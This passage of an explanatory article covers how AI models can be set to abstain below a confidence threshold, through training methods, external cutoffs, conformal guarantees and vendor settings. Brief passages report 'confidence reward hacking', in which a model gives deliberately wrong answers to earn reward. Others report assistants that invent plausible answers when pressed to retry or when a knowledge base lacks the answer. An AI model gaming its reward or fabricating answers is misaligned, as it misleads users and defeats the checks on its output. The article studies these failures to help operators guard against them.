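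A more capable model should also answer more often at the same threshold, and there is some evidence that this happens with RLEC. When He and colleagues let the larger model write longer working in both training and testing, its accuracy on AIME at a threshold of 0 rose from 27 to 39 per cent. On similar problems held back from training, it abstained less at a threshold of 90 per cent than the version limited to shorter working. An operator who made this upgrade could keep the same threshold in the prompt and get more answers.

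### How far the results can be trusted

The case for removing the division is stronger than the case for gradually raising *b*. When trained with *b* fixed at 0.5, the smaller model took about 400 steps to separate the thresholds clearly, but ended with a lower shortfall than RLEC (0.008 against 0.013) and a higher score (0.222 against 0.214). The researchers preferred the gradual version because it separated the thresholds earlier and got slightly more questions right at a threshold of 0 (57.4 per cent against 57.2). They trained each version only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

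Shortfall is also a poor test of whether a model follows the threshold. The version with *b* fixed at 1 behaved almost identically at every threshold, yet its average shortfall across the eight sets, weighted equally, was 0.109, slightly better than RLEC's 0.114.

According to He and colleagues, RLEC is the first reported success in training a single model to follow any stated threshold. The evidence so far comes from one recent preprint, which tested two models from the same family, both far smaller than the leading commercial assistants. The tests used questions with short, checkable answers and put the threshold next to each question. They do not show whether the model would still follow a threshold placed in a deployed assistant's system prompt, or one worded differently than in training.

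The range of thresholds is limited too. Training covered thresholds up to 90 per cent, and the AIME tests went up to 95 per cent, where the model still behaved sensibly. The office worker with the customs form needs about 79 per cent, which is within the trained range, but the plaque buyer needs 99 per cent, which is above both limits.

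## Setting the cutoff outside the model

With a stated threshold, the model decides whether to answer, but an external cutoff leaves that decision to a simple program. The model writes an answer to every question, a separate step gives the answer a confidence score, and a rule releases the answer only if its score reaches the cutoff. Otherwise the user sees "I don't know" or is transferred to a person. In the RiskEval tests, a rule like this would have raised all ten models' scores on the expert-level problems.

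A cutoff of 0.75 works as a threshold of 75 per cent only if the score is calibrated. If it isn't, an operator has to test different cutoffs to find one that gives the results she wants.

### Where the score comes from

The easiest way to get a score is to ask the model how confident it is. This adds only a few words to each reply and works with any model, but models not trained to do this tend to overstate their confidence.

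Semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of several answers to the same question, can also be computed from the model's text alone. But generating ten answers costs roughly ten times as much as generating one, and comparing their meanings adds to the cost.

A third source is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and predicts whether the answer is right. A developer fits the probe once, on answers already marked right or wrong, and running it then takes almost no compute. The probe requires access to the activations, and Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this access is often unavailable for the stronger proprietary models.

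Probes have had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues compared four scores on factual questions and found that a probe was the most consistent. But the probe that Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested in *Beyond Binary Rewards* ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The studies used different models and tasks, so operators should test a probe on their own questions before relying on it.

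Damani and colleagues also tried using the average probability of the words in the answer as a score. It ranked right answers above wrong ones 72 per cent of the time, the best result on their main question set. But as an estimate of the probability of being right, it was off by 36 percentage points on average. The model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so it assigns the words a probability close to 100 per cent when it writes the answer down. The score would suit an operator who finds her cutoff by testing, but it would mislead a user who typed in "75 per cent" and expected only answers with at least a 75 per cent chance of being right.

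### Training a model to report its confidence

Damani and colleagues introduced RLCR, the method that He and colleagues compared with RLEC. RLCR trains the model to state a confidence *q* with each answer. The reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. The squared terms are the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities.

Suppose an answer has an 80 per cent chance of being right. The model earns 0.64 on average if it states a confidence of 0.8, 0.60 if it claims to be certain, and 0.55 if it says 0.5. In general, the model does best by stating the true probability *p*, which earns *p*² on average. Because *p*² rises with *p*, it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

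A carelessly designed reward can encourage deliberate mistakes. With the Brier penalty alone, the honest answer given with 80 per cent confidence loses 0.16 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0 per cent confidence loses nothing. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this "confidence reward hacking" in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* and show that it can happen on practical question sets. Under RLCR, the deliberate mistake earns 0 and the honest answer earns 0.64 on average.

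Tan and colleagues also derive such rewards from the exam scheme, in which a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). They treat a stated confidence *c* as a decision to answer at every threshold below *c* and abstain at every threshold above it. They then add up the scores over all thresholds, giving each threshold a weight *w*(*t*):

right answer: ∫₀ᶜ *w*(*t*) d*t*

wrong answer: −∫₀ᶜ *w*(*t*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) d*t*

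With weights of 2(1 − *t*), the integrals are 1 − (1 − *c*)² for a correct answer and −*c*² for a wrong one, which is RLCR's reward. RLCR therefore trains a model for every threshold at once without putting a threshold in the prompt. Other weights favour overconfidence or underconfidence, and in Tan and colleagues' experiments, models trained with them tended to err in the expected direction.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA questions, some with the necessary paragraphs missing. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 37 percentage points. RLCR cut this to 3 points, with almost the same share of right answers. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, a summary for general readers, reports a reduction of "up to 90 percent", which matches that result. On six unfamiliar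 question sets, the gap fell from 46 points to 21, which is still too wide for a user to read the model's confidence as a probability.

### Training for coverage at a chosen error rate

A calibrated model that gives most of its answers the same confidence is of little use to an operator who needs very few errors. Rodriguez and Rohrbach designed a reward called CARE to separate those answers. During training, it pools 384 recent answers to different questions and sorts them by confidence. For each of several error rates, such as 5 per cent, it finds the lowest confidence cutoff that keeps the answers above it within that rate. Right answers then earn points for being above the cutoff and wrong ones for being below it, with more points for greater distance. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.7 earns points if the cutoff for a strict error rate is 0.9, and loses points if the cutoff for a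 lenient one is 0.4. CARE also rewards the model for varying its confidence numbers instead of repeating 0.8 and 0.9.

The table shows how many questions a 7-billion-parameter model could answer with at most 5 per cent errors:

| Training questions | Test questions | RLCR | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.8% | 42.4% |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 34.7% | 74.7% |
| HotpotQA | Six unfamiliar sets | 12.3% | 23.6% |

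The gains were less reliable on a smaller model, Gemma 4 E2B. After training on mathematics, its coverage of mathematics questions at a 5 per cent error rate was still only 0.7 per cent. After training on HotpotQA, its coverage on the unfamiliar sets was lower with CARE (5.0 per cent) than with RLCR (7.8 per cent).

All these figures use the cutoff that works best on the test questions, which nobody can know until the answers have been marked. An operator has to choose a cutoff in advance, using other questions, and would need to leave some margin for bad luck.

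### Accuracy first, abstention afterwards

TruthRL outperformed an external cutoff because it gave better answers, so Zhang and colleagues proposed TAPS, which trains a model only for accuracy and adds the cutoff afterwards. In training, a right answer earns 1 point and any other response, including "I don't know", loses 1.

They compared TAPS with three methods that teach the model itself to abstain: TruthRL, R-Tuning and UCPO. R-Tuning trains on examples that pair "I don't know" with questions the model got wrong, and UCPO adjusts the reward for abstaining as training proceeds. The table shows how often answers were wrong, averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions. In each row, all the methods answer the same share of questions, and both cutoffs use a probe.

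| Abstention training | Its error rate | Cutoff on the untrained model | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 27.4% | 31.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TAPS's average error rate was 8.1 percentage points lower than R-Tuning's, 9.4 lower than UCPO's and 1.5 lower than TruthRL's. A cutoff alone beat R-Tuning and UCPO, but beating TruthRL also required the accuracy training. Even then, TAPS won only 17 of 27 comparisons with TruthRL. Its lower average came from one model, Qwen3-8B, where its error rate was about 5 points lower. On the other two models its error rate was 0.3 points higher on average, so it was about as accurate as TruthRL there, with the advantage of adjustable coverage.

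Accuracy training sometimes weakened the model's own confidence signals, especially in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe refitted after training degraded much less. Operators should therefore expect to refit the probe and choose a new cutoff when their supplier updates the model.

### Equal steps with unequal effects

A product could offer its users the cutoff as a slider from 0 to 1. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, shows why this could behave strangely. He gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, with up to 18 still frames from each video. A rule outside the model compared its stated confidence with various cutoffs:

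| Cutoff | Answers released | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 292 | 97.3% | 22.6% |
| 0.63 | 263 | 87.7% | 17.9% |
| 0.71 | 191 | 63.7% | 9.4% |
| 0.83 | 189 | 63.0% | 9.0% |
| 0.92 | 52 | 17.3% | 1.9% |

Raising the cutoff from 0.71 to 0.83 withheld only two more answers, but raising it from 0.83 to 0.92 withheld another 137. The model's confidence scores were mostly round numbers such as 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so raising the cutoff had almost no effect until it passed one of them. A user who moved the slider a little and saw no change might push it further and lose nearly all the answers.

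An operator can avoid this by offering a few settings and describing each by its measured results. One description might read "answers about two questions in three, and about one answer in eleven is wrong". The operator needs enough test questions to support such a claim. The 1.9 per cent error rate in the last row comes from a single mistake in 52 answers, and a model with a true error rate of 8 per cent could do as well by luck.

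Ortiz then cut the evidence to six frames per video. Without a cutoff, the error rate rose from 23.6 to 27.4 per cent. With the cutoff at 0.71, coverage fell from 63.7 to 53.7 per cent, while the error rate among answers barely changed, at 9.3 per cent.

Ortiz regards this as a failure because the model's median confidence was still 0.9 after it had lost two-thirds of the frames. That seems too harsh a verdict on the cutoff, which kept the error rate unchanged. Ortiz also acknowledges that losing two-thirds of the frames does not mean losing two-thirds of the useful information, since neighbouring frames often show the same thing.

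The breakdown by type of question is more worrying, because it shows two changes that cancelled out in the average. On questions about what was in the video, such as who or where, coverage stayed at 81 per cent but the error rate among answers rose from 7.4 to 13.6 per cent. On questions about the order of events, the model answered fewer but got a larger share of them right. The groups are small, though, and the rise in the error rate on the first type of question was only from 6 wrong answers to 11.

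### From an accuracy target to a cutoff

Suppose the operator of a museum's assistant wants at most 5 per cent of its answers to be wrong. She can find a cutoff in four steps:

1. Collect questions like those visitors ask, and have the model answer and score all of them.
2. Mark each answer right or wrong.
3. For each possible cutoff, count the answers it would release and the mistakes among them.
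4. Choose the lowest cutoff at which the count is good enough to support the 5 per cent limit.

The last step needs a statistical bound, because a few correct answers are only weak evidence of a low error rate. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of seeing no mistakes in *n* independent answers is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 5 per cent, the chance that 59 answers are all correct is 4.8 per cent. If she sees no mistakes in 59 answers, she can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is at most 5 per cent. To say with the same confidence that it is at most 1 per cent, she needs 299 answers without a mistake.

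These numbers count only released answers. If a strict cutoff releases one answer in five, she has to mark about 1,500 to get 299. Mistakes also raise the number she needs. To support the 5 per cent limit, she needs 93 released answers if one is wrong and 124 if two are. She can use the Clopper–Pearson bound to do this calculation for any number of mistakes.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested this procedure on school science questions, with a limit of 10 per cent errors. Each of 500 trials split the marked questions at random, using about 586 to choose the cutoff and the same number to test it. The error rate should have exceeded the limit in at most 5 per cent of the trials, but it did so in 9 to 11 per cent, depending on the model.

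They blame the small samples, but the Clopper–Pearson bound allows for sample size by becoming stricter when there are fewer answers. A more likely cause is that the procedure tried 100 cutoffs and kept the most lenient one that passed, so it had 100 chances to find one that passed by luck. The test questions also vary by chance. An operator can avoid the repeated-tries problem by choosing a cutoff on one set of questions and applying the bound to a fresh set.

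### What conformal risk control guarantees

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) describes another way to choose a cutoff from marked examples. In its simplest use here, a question counts as a loss of 1 if the assistant gives a wrong answer, and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. With *n* marked questions, the operator picks the lowest cutoff for which:

(wrong answers released + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ limit

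The added 1 allows for the next answer being wrong. With 199 marked questions and a limit of 5 per cent, the cutoff may let through at most 9 wrong answers, because (9 + 1)/(199 + 1) is 5 per cent.

The guarantee holds on average over both the marked sample and the new question, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If many museums each drew their own sample and followed the rule, on average at most 5 per cent of all their visitors' questions would get wrong answers. One museum could still draw an unusually easy sample, set its cutoff too low and exceed 5 per cent for as long as it used that cutoff.

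The 5 per cent is also a share of all questions, not of the answers given. In the ten-question example, a threshold of 75 per cent produced 0.5 expected mistakes, which is 5 per cent of the ten questions but 12.5 per cent of the four answers. A visitor who reads "at most 5 per cent errors" will probably assume it means a share of the answers she sees.

The simple rule cannot be applied directly to the error rate among released answers, because it requires a loss that never rises as the cutoff becomes stricter. A stricter cutoff never increases the number of wrong answers released, but it can increase their share. For example, if one of ten released answers is wrong and a stricter cutoff withholds three correct ones, the error rate rises from 10 to about 14 per cent. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that when a loss does not meet this requirement, the true loss can exceed the limit by almost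 any amount.

Two recent papers relax the requirement. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on stability, which roughly means that adding one example should barely change the result of the chosen cutoff. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that control is still possible if the marked sample is large enough compared with the number of cutoffs tried.

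### When the questions or the prompt change

All these methods assume that new questions come from the same mixture as the marked ones. Even when they do, the average error rate can be low while one group is badly served. For example, an assistant with an error rate of 1 per cent on nine-tenths of its answers and 41 per cent on the rest has an average error rate of 5 per cent.

If the neglected group then grows, the average error rate can exceed the limit too. Salem and colleagues chose cutoffs on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested them on a mixture that was half hard questions. The error rate exceeded the 10 per cent limit in 47 per cent of trials with Qwen3-4B, 32 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B and 15 per cent with Gemma 3 4B. Qwen3-4B's error rate averaged 9.9 per cent, so its cutoff had lost its safety margin but had not failed completely.

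Setting a separate cutoff for each difficulty group eliminated the failures for Qwen and Llama. But the operator then needs enough marked examples in every group and a way to tell which group a new question belongs to. Stricter guarantees also reduce coverage. On the original mixture, Salem and colleagues' full method, which certifies every group at once, cut Qwen's coverage from 84.9 to 47.8 per cent.

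Changing the prompt can make a cutoff less reliable than changing the questions does. When the researchers changed the prompt to ask Qwen to reason step by step, the answers that passed the old cutoff had a 20.3 per cent error rate, twice the limit. Choosing a new cutoff using marked answers from the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7 per cent, but coverage fell from 67.4 to 36.0 per cent. Wording the prompt more formally made hardly any difference, but an operator could not have known in advance which change was harmless.

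Errors in marking mostly make the cutoff too strict. When Salem and colleagues reversed 10 per cent of the marks at random, Qwen's coverage fell from 84.9 to 8.5 per cent. Careless marking could therefore make a good assistant abstain on most questions.

### Compared with a threshold in the prompt

Setting the threshold with a sentence in the prompt takes much less work than setting a cutoff outside the model. It needs no marked examples or extra software, and a model that abstains early can skip writing an answer. With an external cutoff, the model has to write every answer, including those that are thrown away. But an operator who relies on a prompt without marked examples doesn't know what error rate she is getting, so she has to trust the model.

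The external cutoff is easier to audit. Ortiz recorded the model's own decisions to abstain but let only the rule control which answers were released, so that the system's designer could inspect and control every abstention. An operator who logs each answer, score and cutoff can explain why the assistant withheld an answer. She can also test a different cutoff on last month's logs in seconds, whereas testing a new threshold in the prompt means running every question through the model again.

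Prompts have an advantage over an external cutoff in long conversations and documents. An external cutoff needs a distinct answer to score, such as the answer to a trivia question. To apply one to a draft contract, a system would have to split the text into claims and score each one, while a model following a prompt can at least try to leave out clauses in which it has low confidence.

Users can write a threshold into a prompt themselves, but they can change an external cutoff only if the operator gives them a control for it. Unlike a prompt, that control can reveal a withheld answer immediately, because the answer already exists. With a "show it anyway" button, the quiz player could see the assistant's best guess, while the plaque buyer could leave it hidden and phone the archive.

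## Operator settings, cautious modes and who may change them

Several companies already sell assistants with a setting for how readily they answer. Most of these products draw their answers from the operator's own documents, known as a knowledge base. The assistant searches for relevant passages, and a language model then writes an answer from them. A threshold can apply to a score for the passages or for the finished answer, and that score may measure something other than the probability that the answer is right.

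### What the settings measure

IBM's watsonx Orchestrate, a platform for building business assistants, has a threshold for each stage. IBM describes the first as the minimum confidence that the retrieved documents answer the user's question. The second is the minimum confidence that the documents and the written response both answer it. An operator can set each to Off, Lowest, Low (the default), High or Highest. If the confidence is too low, the assistant replies "I don't know".

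Both thresholds work only in "classic" mode, where the system always searches, writes a response and returns it. In "dynamic" mode, the assistant can use the documents in any way, and the platform ignores both settings. Dynamic mode is now the default, although IBM's *Creating knowledge bases*, which covers an earlier version, gives classic mode as the default. An operator who sets both thresholds to Highest without choosing a mode therefore gets no threshold. IBM's sample file sets both thresholds to Low and names no mode, so by IBM's description they would have no effect.

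Enjo, which makes support assistants for Slack and Microsoft Teams, has a slider that sets a relevance threshold for documents only. According to Enjo's *Advanced*, the assistant scores each document's relevance to the question and uses only those that reach the threshold. The threshold can be set from 60 to 95 and is 80 by default.

A separate menu controls what happens when the assistant finds a possible match but isn't sure of it. Enjo's *AI Agent Answer Behavior* lists three choices: an AI-generated reply based on the partial match, a message written by the operator, or silence, which is available only in group channels. With the first choice, the assistant answers despite low confidence instead of abstaining. The guide gives no number for "low confidence", so operators can choose what the assistant does when it is unsure but can't set the threshold.

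The "strictness" setting in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI On Your Data also filters documents. It runs from 1 to 5, with 3 as the default, and higher values remove more documents with low similarity to the question. Microsoft has deprecated the whole feature and recommends moving to Foundry IQ, a newer service. Microsoft says in one notice that the old feature stops working when the GPT-4.1 models retire, while in another it gives a retirement date of 14 October 2026. Microsoft's *Migrate agentic retrieval code to the latest version* describes newer retrieval software with a setting named "rerankerThreshold". A reranker sorts search results by relevance, so this setting also appears to filter documents.

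Filtering documents more strictly does not always make an assistant more cautious. Azure has a separate setting that limits responses to the operator's data. When it is off, the model adds its own knowledge to the search results. A strictness of 5 could then leave the model with fewer documents and make it rely more on its own knowledge.

Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models, checks the finished response instead. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a grounding score, which measures whether the source text supports the response, and a relevance score, which measures whether the response addresses the question. An operator can set a threshold for each between 0 and 0.99, and the system blocks any response that scores below either threshold. If the source gives the capitals of the UK and Japan and the user asks for Japan's, "The capital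 of Japan is London" fails on grounding and "The capital of UK is London" fails on relevance.

The same threshold can have different effects in Bedrock's two versions of the check. The Classic version lowers the grounding score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences, while the Standard version allows for reasoning and conversational phrasing. AWS therefore advises operators to retest their thresholds after switching. An operator can switch by accident, because updating the settings without naming the version resets the check to Classic.

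Similarly, Google Cloud's *Data store tool settings* let an operator set the minimum confidence that the operator's documents support all the information in a response, using five levels from VERY_LOW to VERY_HIGH. A newer Google API expresses this groundedness threshold as a number from 1 to 5.

A separate Google tool scores how well a text agrees with a set of supplied facts. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* gives an example answer that correctly names James Cameron as the director of *Titanic* but wrongly says Brad Pitt starred in it with Kate Winslet. The answer scores 0.54 because the score roughly measures the share of claims that the facts support. An operator who set a cutoff of 0.5, thinking it meant a 50 per cent chance of being right, would release this answer despite its mistake.

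Google also once had a threshold that decided whether to search the web, not whether to answer. Google scored a request for a poem about peonies at 0.13 and a question about the latest Formula 1 winner at 0.97, because the second needed a search far more. According to a note quoted in the forum thread *googleSearchRetrieval on gemini 2 flash*, this setting worked only with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The main settings compare as follows:

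| Setting | What the threshold applies to | Values |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, retrieval | Whether the documents answer the question | Off to Highest |
| IBM, response | Whether the documents and the response answer the question | Off to Highest |
| Enjo, knowledge relevance | Relevance of each document | 60 to 95 |
| Azure, strictness | Similarity of each document to the question | 1 to 5 |
| Bedrock, grounding | Support for the response in the source | 0 to 0.99 |
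| Bedrock, relevance | Whether the response addresses the question | 0 to 0.99 |
| Google data store, grounding | Support for the whole response in the documents | VERY_LOW to VERY_HIGH |

An answer can pass the checks on relevance and support and still be false. One of AWS's examples is a bank's list of charges, which gives the monthly fee for a checking account as $10. If the bank had raised the fee to $12 without updating the list, the assistant could still tell a customer that the fee is $10, because the list is relevant and fully supports that answer.

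If one page in twenty is out of date in this way, and customers ask about every page equally often, about 5 per cent of fully supported answers will be wrong. Raising the grounding threshold can't fix that. The threshold can also block true answers, because Bedrock treats any information missing from the source as ungrounded.

Two smaller vendors describe settings that sound closer to a true abstention threshold. Aisuru offers five levels for how certain the assistant must be before it responds. *Knowledge Check in the knowledge base*, a help page from the chatbot company moin.ai, describes a switch that makes the assistant respond only if it is very certain that the content is correct and the necessary facts are available. An operator would still have to test either setting on questions with known answers to find out how often "very certain" answers are right.

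### Named levels and modes

A mode is a named set of behaviours. In a cautious mode, an assistant might apply a high threshold, check its sources before answering and refer doubtful questions to a person. A balanced mode might give uncertain answers with a warning. An exhaustive mode might list every plausible answer and mark the weak ones, which would suit a researcher who plans to check them all.

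A mode can therefore cover replies that do not fit a single percentage, such as a long report or a list of drug interactions. It also spares people from converting harms into numbers. But the vendor decides what the mode includes, and some people may find a mode labelled "cautious" reckless. The plaque buyer needs a threshold of 99 per cent, and she can't tell from the label alone whether she is getting it.

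Some products name the settings of a single threshold. The customer service software Zoho Desk has levels called Exact, Confident and Possible. Ajith, in *Control the precision of answer bot responses*, describes these as high, medium and fair accuracy, but they set how closely the question must match the operator's help articles. At the Exact level, the bot answers "How to reset my password?" only if it finds an article with a similar title, even if that article is outdated.

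Vendors could make modes much more informative by publishing each one's coverage and error rate, as an operator can for a few cutoff settings. Ajith gives no such rates for Zoho's three levels, and IBM and Google give none in describing theirs. A vendor's figures might not hold for another business, though, because the rates depend on the operator's documents and on the questions people ask. The vendor could instead supply a tool that measures the rates on the operator's own questions. Bedrock already has an option that reports what a check detects without blocking the response, so an operator can see what a threshold would have withheld.

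Rates can also change after an operator has measured them. Google recommends a default model for writing responses but may replace it over time, and it warns that the assistant's behaviour may then change. Operators who want stable results can select a specific model instead.

In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot also let users choose between Creative, Balanced and Precise styles. Each style set accuracy, tone and length together, so users could not choose careful answers in a lively style.

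### A law firm that could not turn guessing off

An operator may have no suitable setting at all. In May 2026 Spencer Johnson, who works for a law firm, posted *How do I disable suggestions and guesses in the CSM chat bot* on a forum run by the software company Atlassian (Johnson, 2026). He wrote that the firm had put Atlassian's customer service chatbot on its website and configured it to rely only on the firm's knowledge base. When the answer wasn't there, the bot sometimes produced what looked like educated guesses. It also offered to do things it could not do.

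Johnson wanted the bot always to say that it did not know and refer the person to the firm's staff. One Atlassian employee replied that the bot's responses were tied to the knowledge sources. Johnson disagreed, saying that in the firm's experience the bot regularly invented answers that sounded like intelligent legal advice. A second employee wrote that Atlassian had designed the bot not to guess and did not see this behaviour in its own use. Both employees suggested opening a support ticket, and Johnson agreed.

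This is one customer's account, and Atlassian had not yet examined the firm's configuration, so a faulty set-up could have been the cause. But nobody in the thread could point Johnson to a setting for how much support an answer needs. The instruction "Use only these documents" limits the bot's sources, but the bot may still answer from a passage that doesn't fully support the answer. Without a threshold, Johnson's remaining option was to remove the bot, which he said the firm would do if it could not stop the guessing.

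An instruction in the prompt might have helped, but it would not have given him the certainty he wanted. Microsoft warns operators that the system message is only guidance and that the model might not follow all of it. IBM's customers have also asked for a firmer control. A September 2024 request, *Base LLM configuration to disable General Purpose answering*, asked for a way to turn off general-purpose answers in watsonx Orchestrate, and IBM lists it as delivered.

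This kind of strictness is probably sensible for a law firm. A wrong answer about a filing deadline could lose a client's case, while "I don't know" sends the person to staff who can help.

### Asking again after "I don't know"

Users can also change a threshold without knowing that it exists. The workplace messaging service Slack warns in its guidance for Slackbot, its AI assistant, that if Slackbot says it does not know and the user asks it to try again without new instructions, it is likely to make things up to give a satisfying answer.

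Suppose Slackbot abstains because its best guess at the date of an office move has a 30 per cent chance of being right. The user types "try again", and Slackbot gives the same guess, though it is no more likely to be right. The user has in effect lowered the threshold to below 30 per cent, but probably believes that Slackbot has looked harder.

Slack advises users to name specific channels or people to search, which can raise the chance of a right answer because it gives the assistant new evidence. Slack also suggests asking the same question in a new chat to see whether the reply is consistent, a manual version of comparing several sampled answers.

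Retries are risky because users make them on the questions where the assistant was least sure. In the ten-question example, if a user pressed for all six answers withheld at a threshold of 75 per cent, on average 57 per cent of them would be wrong, even though the operator's settings would still show the same threshold.

Slack can detect some made-up content, such as links to messages that do not exist, and replaces it with a notice. It has no such check for a wrong date that looks plausible. A "show it anyway" button would let the user choose to see a withheld answer knowing it might be wrong, especially if the answer appeared with its confidence score.

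### Who should set the threshold

The argument for letting users and operators set the threshold is that the harm from a mistake or an abstention varies from case to case, and the people it affects know it best.

The consequences of a mistake differ between applications. AWS's *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications* says that a customer-facing financial application may need a high threshold. A user setting would add little to an assistant with a narrow job, such as the garage chain's stock checker.

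A bigger problem is that the operator usually sets the threshold while the user bears much of the harm. Suppose a shop's assistant passes a question to staff whenever it abstains. This costs the shop £4 in wages and the customer £1 in waiting time. A wrong answer costs the shop £6 in handling a complaint and the customer £30. If a right answer costs nothing, the earlier formula gives these thresholds:

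| Whose costs count | Cost of abstaining | Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's | £4 | £6 | 33% |
| The customer's | £1 | £30 | 97% |
| Both | £5 | £36 | 86% |

A shop that considered only its own costs would release answers that are probably wrong. Better information would not help, because the shop would already know those costs. If the law made it repay the customer's £30, its threshold would rise to 89 per cent, close to the threshold based on both sides' costs.

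Vendors' documentation shows signs of this pressure. Moin.ai leaves its knowledge check off by default and warns that it may reduce the automation rate, the share of requests that the chatbot handles without a person. Higher Logic's *Manage Advanced AI Settings* describes a setting that goes up to 100 and defaults to 1, the most permissive value. The company, which makes software for online communities, advises keeping the default unless the operator wants fewer low-confidence answers. These choices may simply reflect customers' complaints about bots that never answer, so they do not prove that vendors neglect accuracy. But they show that refusals cause operators problems they can see, whereas a user who acts on a wrong answer may never report it.

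Letting users decide removes that conflict but leaves out people outside the conversation. A landlord might ask how much notice he must give before raising the rent. If the answer is wrong, his tenant may pay too much for months. The landlord could reasonably set a low threshold if he expects to lose nothing by the mistake.

Users may also misjudge how much a wrong answer would harm them. The office worker with the customs form can calculate her threshold of 79 per cent only if she knows that a mistake on the form will get the parcel sent back and waste an hour. Someone who has never posted a parcel abroad may not know this, but the assistant might. Experiments can test whether people choose well when they do have the information.

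Even if users know their costs best, they do not have to choose the percentage themselves. The plaque buyer can tell the assistant that an error would cost £400 and a phone call £4. Software can then calculate the percentage, so she does not need to know that 90 per cent is too low.

These objections limit the argument, but they support sharing the decision rather than leaving it to the developer, who knows even less about the landlord's tenant or the plaque. Shared control would include a default for people who choose nothing and limits on what others can change.

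### Defaults, floors and room to adjust

The default matters most for users who never open the settings, including those who do not know they exist. An operator with a narrow product can base the default on how much harm a wrong answer or an abstention would do on a typical question, to users as well as to itself. A general assistant has no typical question, so its default should probably be easy to change.

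A floor is the lowest threshold a user can set. The operator of a pharmacy assistant might set a default of 95 per cent for questions about doses and a floor of 90. A cautious user could then raise the threshold to 99, but no user could lower it to 50. The floor protects users who misjudge the risk, as well as third parties such as a child whose parent is asking.

Floors can also do harm, because abstaining is not always safe. If the pharmacy is closed and the user has no one else to ask, an answer with an 85 per cent chance of being right may be better than none. An operator might also set a very high floor to avoid blame, leaving users to find worse answers elsewhere. A floor is therefore easiest to justify where mistakes are serious and the assistant can refer users to someone who will answer, and there is little reason to set one for low-stakes uses such as pub quiz questions.

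Model developers have their own rules about who can change what. The first version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its May 2024 document on how its models should behave, ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Neither this ranking nor OpenAI's later summary of the hallucination preprint sets a threshold. When an operator's instructions conflict with a user's, the operator's normally take priority. If a system prompt sets a threshold of 90 per cent and the user writes "just guess", the model should keep to 90 per cent unless the operator has allowed otherwise.

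Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a similar structure. Anthropic sets the outer limits, operators can adjust Claude's behaviour within them, and users can adjust it further within what the operator allows. That leaves room for a default, a floor and a range for users, although the constitution doesn't specify a percentage.

Under the constitution, Claude should also express neither more nor less confidence than it has. An operator could lower the threshold so that Claude guesses more often, but Claude should still make clear which answers are guesses. It should also tell users when it cannot help, so that they can look elsewhere. Enjo's silent option would fit poorly with that rule, because a user who gets no reply can't tell whether the assistant abstained or never saw the question.

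Both documents describe what the models should do, but a model may still deviate when a user asks a third time. A floor set by a rule outside the model is harder to get around by asking again, because the rule scores every reply the same way. Each retry still produces a new answer that might pass by luck. An operator can reduce that risk by limiting retries or by requiring the user to add new information first.

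## Whether people choose thresholds that suit their needs

To choose a threshold well, a person has to know what a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention are worth to her, turn those values into a percentage, and know how the assistant will behave at that setting. The plaque buyer knows that a mistake would cost £400 and a phone call £4, but she may not realise that this puts her threshold at 99 per cent. Even if she types in 99, an overconfident assistant may give her the wrong year.

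Users can do little about how an assistant responds. Kumaran and colleagues found that the models they tested reacted very differently to the same prompt, so a user who had learned what "80 per cent" does on one assistant could be quite wrong about what it does on another.

There appears to be no published experiment testing whether people set a language model's abstention threshold to suit their needs. The nearest evidence comes from people who set alarms, sat exams that deduct marks for mistakes, or used a chatbot's answers. How much their errors matter depends on the consequences of a badly set threshold.

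### What a poor choice costs

The table shows the expected score in the ten-question example for four thresholds and three error penalties. The right thresholds for penalties of 1, 3 and 9 are 50, 75 and 90 per cent.

| Threshold set | Questions answered | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 3.6 | 1.2 | −6.0 |
| 65% | 5 | 3.4 | 1.8 | −3.0 |
| 75% | 4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
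| 90% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

(The assistant answers only when its confidence is above the threshold, so at 50 per cent it withholds the answer with a confidence of exactly 0.50.)

With a penalty of 3, setting the threshold at 65 per cent instead of 75 lowers a user's score from 2.0 to 1.8. With a penalty of 9, setting it at 50 per cent instead of 90 lowers the score from 0.5 to −6.0. With a penalty of 1, setting it at 90 per cent instead of 50 lowers the score from 3.6 to 0.9.

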